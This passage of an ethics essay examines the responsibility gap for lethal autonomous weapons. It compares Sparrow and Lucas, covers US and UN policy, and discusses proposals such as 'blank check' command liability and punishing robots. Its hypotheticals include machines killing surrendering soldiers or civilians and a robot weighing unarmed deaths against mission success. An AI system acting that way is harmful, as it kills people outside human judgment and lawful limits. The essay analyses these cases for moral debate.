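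For more sophisticated machines, Schieman proposes treating them much as the law treats teenagers, who may drive or work but only within limits. Armed forces should assume that a machine understands less than it appears to, allow it less freedom than it could technically use, and guard first against the worst outcomes. This sensible advice would prevent many wrongful killings and make it easier to find the person at fault when a commander ignored it. But it leaves open who is to blame when a commander has followed it and the machine still kills prisoners.

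Schieman writes that if blaming the commander is unfair, "so much the worse for fairness", because only commanders can make sure that killing stays within the rules. He supports this with the Yamashita case, a troubling precedent. Yamashita's lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications, so he had lost control of the troops in Manila. If so, he was in much the same position as an officer who has lost contact with a robot. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that Schieman also quotes, is less strict on commanders. It makes them liable only if they did not take all feasible measures against a crime when they knew of it or had information from which they should have concluded that it was happening or about to happen.

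### Whether an officer can agree to take the blame

Royakkers and Olsthoorn try to remove the unfairness instead of accepting it. They start from the decision to deploy. However autonomous a robot is, somebody planned the operation, set limits and sent the robot. They cite Armin Krishnan's rule that the manufacturer is at fault if a robot strays outside its specified parameters, and the commander is at fault if the circumstances made its use illegal. The rule doesn't cover a robot that stays within its parameters on a lawful mission and still kills wrongly. They also admit that blaming a commander for a malfunction may be unjust. In 2007 a robotic gun in South Africa malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers.

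For robots that learn, they adopt Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a sufficiently senior officer could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robot did as one of the burdens of high rank. If nobody would sign, the robot should not be deployed.

Signing a blank check answers part of Sparrow's objection. An officer who volunteered cannot protest that the army imposed the risk without asking, although some volunteers will be less willing than they look, because refusing might end their careers. The arrangement would also give senior officers a strong reason to be careful. But Royakkers and Olsthoorn hold that people are responsible only for what they decide freely and knowingly. An officer who signs a blank check does so freely, but without knowing what the robot will do.

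Agreeing to bear the consequences of an act is also different from deserving blame for it. A father may pay his son's fine, but no decent court would let him serve his son's sentence for murder. Similarly, an officer who signed could fairly lose a command or have to explain the deaths to the families. But convicting that officer of a massacre would punish someone who did not commit one, despite the officer's consent.

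Accepting a known risk is different from accepting responsibility for whatever a weapon does. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers about once in a thousand engagements, and an officer orders five thousand. The officer should expect about five such attacks and cannot call them unforeseeable. If the mission did not justify that risk, or a safer weapon was available, the officer was wrong to take it, so blame is fair and Sparrow's charge of unfairness fails. If the risk was reasonable, the officer did nothing wrong, and Sparrow is right that punishment would be unfair.

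### American policy and the UN talks

American policy resembles Precept 6 but is looser. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Its stated aim in 2012 was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could cause "unintended engagements" (quoted in Anderson and Waxman 2017). Lucas told his Santa Clara audience that under the rules of the time a robot could be autonomous or lethal but not both. That reading was too strict, since the directive allowed automatic defenses like those of Aegis and let senior officials approve other autonomous weapons. The directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care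 and obey the law of war, but it creates no new offense for those who fail to.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but they have not made it a binding rule. At the review conference in November 2026 a clear majority, 98 states by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, wanted to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia and the United States cut the text down and that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". On November 21 the conference agreed only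 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding, and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Lucas had predicted in 2013 that many of the states concerned would find a ban unacceptable. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a binding version of Precept 6 as well as a ban.

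## How Sparrow and Lucas have been compared since

In 2016, nine years after *Killer Robots*, Sparrow and Lucas co-wrote *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, an article about armed robot ships and submarines. They hardly discuss responsibility in it, although they disagree about blame. They describe their perspectives as "somewhat contrasting" and say in a note that they take different sides in the wider debate about autonomous weapons, which they deliberately leave open.

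They discuss what makes war at sea different. Sailors have a duty to rescue people from the water, including enemies, so a robot ship might need to carry life rafts it could launch. Merchant ships have a right to cross the high seas, but their crews might refuse to enter waters patrolled by armed robots, however reliable the robots were.

One of their questions does bear on responsibility. They ask whether an armed robot submarine is a weapon or a vessel. If it is a weapon, the people who deploy it must ensure that its use is lawful. If it is a vessel, it must be able to recognize for itself that an enemy has surrendered. When a warship surrenders after a crewed submarine has already launched a torpedo at it, they write, its destruction is "a tragedy but not a crime". But firing on an enemy that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. The captain is the obvious person to put on trial if the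 ship has a crew, but a robot ship has no captain. Sparrow and Lucas do not say who would be tried instead, although the case is the same as Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers, except that it happens at sea.

Sparrow and Lucas say they disagree about whether machines could judge if an attack is proportionate. Sparrow thinks that machines will not understand the world well enough to do this for the foreseeable future. Lucas is less pessimistic and thinks they might do it better than people. The two add that they may also disagree about whether it is enough for a weapon to make no more mistakes than humans.

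Sparrow and Lucas consider a weapon that consults a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high. Such a weapon would have to estimate its own chance of error, which may be no easier than identifying the target, and a submarine would risk detection each time it contacted its supervisor. They agree that supervision might work against technologically weak enemies but "seems unlikely to be an attractive solution in the longer term". This is awkward for Lucas, because his Precept 6 forbids lethal attacks without human oversight and he comes close here to accepting Sparrow's prediction that the oversight will not last.

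### Sparrow's turn from blame to respect

In the same year, in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow stopped basing his argument on responsibility. He defined an autonomous weapon much more loosely than he had in 2007, as one that chooses its targets without human oversight and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, people cannot be sure what it will attack or why. It need not have anything like goals of its own.

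Sparrow's new argument comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. A soldier who decides whether someone is a lawful target acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that if a robot decides, no human has considered whether that person should live or die.

He then considers the objection that the robot is only a tool and the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a map reference does not know who will die either. Sparrow accepts that some of the weapons then being planned would probably have no agency and would only carry out the intentions of whoever sent them. He suspects that his argument about responsibility needs "richer and more demanding" autonomy than his new definition requires. So for less sophisticated weapons, he largely concedes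 Lucas's point that people remain responsible. But he does not withdraw the older argument, and says that if nobody can be held responsible for a machine's killings, nobody can plausibly claim that the commander acknowledged the victims' humanity.

For weapons that are only tools, Sparrow relies on convention instead. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill people. He takes this to mean that most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats the victim as vermin, which he thinks is enough to justify a ban.

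This argument holds only while the hostility lasts. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts, and to stop finding them disrespectful. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and respect*, denies that autonomous weapons convey a different attitude from accepted ones. It addresses Sparrow's argument about respect, not the one about blame. Sparrow later returned to the theme in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle extends it from autonomous weapons to "autonomous military operations".

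### Fair risk instead of a culprit

Direct comparisons of Sparrow and Lucas appear to be few. Most critics discuss Sparrow alone, even when their own position resembles Lucas's.

Simpson and Müller do not mention Lucas, but like him they treat military robots as engineered products. They say every such product has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have. There may be nobody to blame for a failure beyond that level, such as a bridge failing in the worst rain in 1,000 years. For robots, governments would set the standard and license the weapons, engineers would build them to that standard, and commanders would stay within the limits on use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But the standard might allow a robot to attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the attacks on those civilians.

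Simpson and Müller care most about whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it, and they use an example to show why counting deaths cannot answer that. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That leaves 11 expected deaths, one in the large group and ten in the small one. But the people in the small group could reasonably object to being made less safe for the benefit of the others.

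Robots could avoid this objection if they made everyone safer, even if some people gained more than others. The soldiers they replaced would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less than before. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the robots pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They think robots that patrol a border and attack only armored vehicles and artillery could meet both conditions.

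These conditions are stricter than the Arkin test, which a machine can pass by doing only as well as human soldiers. They also protect people whose greater risk would not show in an average. A machine that attacked fewer civilians overall, but more often mistook farmers carrying tools for fighters, might pass the Arkin test, but the farmers could still complain that it had made them less safe. Simpson and Müller also make regulation a duty of governments, whereas Lucas offers his precepts as voluntary standards.

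The weakest premise is that the robots should be compared with an all-human army. Simpson and Müller liken the robots to a dam that protects villagers from floods but might burst. However, the council that builds the dam did not cause the floods, whereas an invading army creates both the risk from robots and the risk from human troops. Sparrow makes a similar point in *Robots and respect* against the argument that civilians would prefer robots to human troops. He says their consent is in many ways coerced if the attacker offers them only those two threats. Comparing the robots with an all-human army also assumes that the war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller admit that robots might make countries more willing to fight, in which case civilians could be safer in each battle but less safe overall.

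Zac Cogley, a philosopher and AI ethicist, objects in The Gradient that the robots in their examples are only slightly more advanced than existing weapons and make no moral judgments. He is right that their argument does not cover Sparrow's imagined aircraft, but it does cover the machines Lucas has in mind.

### Punishing the machine

Cogley cites both men and rejects something they agree on, that there is no sense in holding the machine responsible. In outline, he argues in The Gradient that:

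1. A robot that works among people has to learn from their criticism, so engineers have good reason to build in "machine guilt". This is a state that records that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and that changes how it judges such actions in future.
2. Blame marks an act as wrong and asks the wrongdoer to acknowledge it.
3. A robot with machine guilt can do wrong and can acknowledge it, so it can deserve blame.
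4. Punishment is supposed to educate, deter, express condemnation and restore trust, and disabling or destroying a robot could do the same.
5. Someone therefore does deserve punishment for the robot's crimes, namely the robot.

Cogley describes a robot that feels no pain and so is not a moral person, which Sparrow thought a machine would have to be before it could be punished. Cogley therefore thinks armies could both punish the robot and risk it in battle.

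He also cites an experiment in which people played a game of finding objects in a room, with a robot called Robovie as the judge. Robovie insisted that players had found only five objects when they had found at least the seven needed to win. Afterwards, 65 percent of the players held it accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. This shows that people are willing to blame robots, but not that robots deserve it, because the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie.

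The third step is the weakest. Software that records an error and corrects itself does much of what Cogley requires of machine guilt, yet few people would say it deserves blame. Cogley suggests that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, without being punished. In that case, punishing a robot looks more like a way to maintain it than a way to give it what it deserves.

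*Punishing Robots* relies less on blame. It begins with four purposes of punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and reprogramming rehabilitates it. A commander can deter it by making its success depend on how it behaves. Suppose it is ordered to clear a house of armed enemies, and the mission has a 90 percent chance of being declared a failure if it kills anyone unarmed. The robot will then kill an unarmed person only if it calculates that its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10 percent. That leaves retribution, which the paper argues matters less than the lives such robots might save. States often give up retribution for other goals, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity after the Second World War.

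The paper perhaps comes closest to comparing Sparrow and Lucas directly. It cites Lucas for the view that existing rules on testing and manufacturers' responsibility are enough for simple machines that cannot recognize what matters morally. For truly autonomous machines, it accepts Sparrow's claim that neither programmers nor commanders can fairly be blamed, and disputes only what he says about the machine.

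The paper's examples undermine that concession to Sparrow. In one, a robot is allowed to kill up to three unarmed people while clearing a house. According to a note, a robot that reached the last room without killing anyone might throw in grenades and kill the three civilians there. The officer who allowed three deaths would bear much of the blame, and according to another note, people who draft bad rules of engagement are to blame for disproportionate attacks. If human orders control the robot well enough to deter it, the people who give those orders are not as powerless as Sparrow supposes.

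### Whether there is a gap at all

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, a post for the US Naval Academy's ethics center, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that an autonomous weapon either really makes decisions or does not. If it does, it is responsible for them, and it also has rights, or at least interests that people must consider. Otherwise, the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible. Robillard thinks that no computer program will ever be conscious, and that what looks like a machine's decision is really the work of many people. He worries that talk of a gap will encourage those people to think they are not responsible.

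The weakest premise in Robillard's argument is that whatever makes decisions is responsible for them. Sparrow's child soldiers are a counterexample, and a machine might be in the same position. The other half of the argument also claims too much, because even if a machine cannot be blamed, it does not follow that some person can. Robillard admits that in real accidents nobody may be responsible, and he suggests strict liability, as in the supply of medicines, as a starting point for sharing out responsibility. But strict liability would not provide the blame that Sparrow asks for. Robillard does not mention Lucas, but they agree that the people behind the machine must answer for it.

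In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) replies more modestly, much as Miller does, that people who deploy an autonomous weapon know it may do something unforeseen and choose to impose that risk on others. This avoids Robillard's all-or-nothing choice, but Sparrow's argument still applies when the risk was reasonable.

### Three differences between Sparrow and Lucas

None of these writers compares Sparrow and Lucas point by point. The two differ about the kind of machine in question, what responsibility means, and whether someone must answer for each death.

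In *Killer Robots* Sparrow is writing about machines with something like ends of their own, while Lucas is writing about scripted ones. Sparrow accepts that people are responsible for what scripted machines do, and Lucas does not want to arm unpredictable ones, so the hard cases fall between the two. Leveringhaus describes one such weapon. It can attack only enemy tanks, but nobody can predict which tank it will attack, or when or where. The weapon has no ends of its own, but it fits Sparrow's looser 2016 definition.

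Simpson and Müller conjecture that makers and operators lose responsibility only when a machine can choose its own ends. On that view, people would remain responsible for the tank-hunter, as Lucas would say. They might also remain responsible for Sparrow's aircraft, because he allows that its reasons for bombing the prisoners could come from goals that a military had programmed. Whoever set those goals would then have to justify leaving out an absolute rule against killing prisoners.

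They also mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow wants someone who deserves blame, while Lucas wants people the law can hold accountable, so that makers pay for random errors and are punished only for negligence. A case that Leveringhaus cites shows the difference. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier, left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the victims' families, even though he had acted outside the chain of command, and charged him with murder. If a well-tested machine had done the shooting, the families could have received the same money, but there might have been nobody to charge.

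Sparrow asks who answers for a particular death, while Lucas mostly asks whether people designed, tested and used the whole system properly. A system can meet its standard and still kill someone wrongfully. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations do not show whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe, because that depends on how many patients have them. An inquiry might likewise find that a weapon attacks civilians no more often than regulators allow, but that finding would be unlikely to satisfy the widow of a civilian it killed. In *Robots and respect* Sparrow says that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot be excused on the grounds that other soldiers kill three. Lucas could answer that the soldier was careless, whereas the makers of a properly tested machine were not.

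Sparrow's demand may also be too broad. Leveringhaus notes that, on one view of killing in war, permissibility depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, not on whether anyone can be held responsible. If so, a machine could permissibly kill an enemy who posed an unjust threat, even if nobody could answer for the death. But that would not excuse the bombing of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who no longer threatened anyone.
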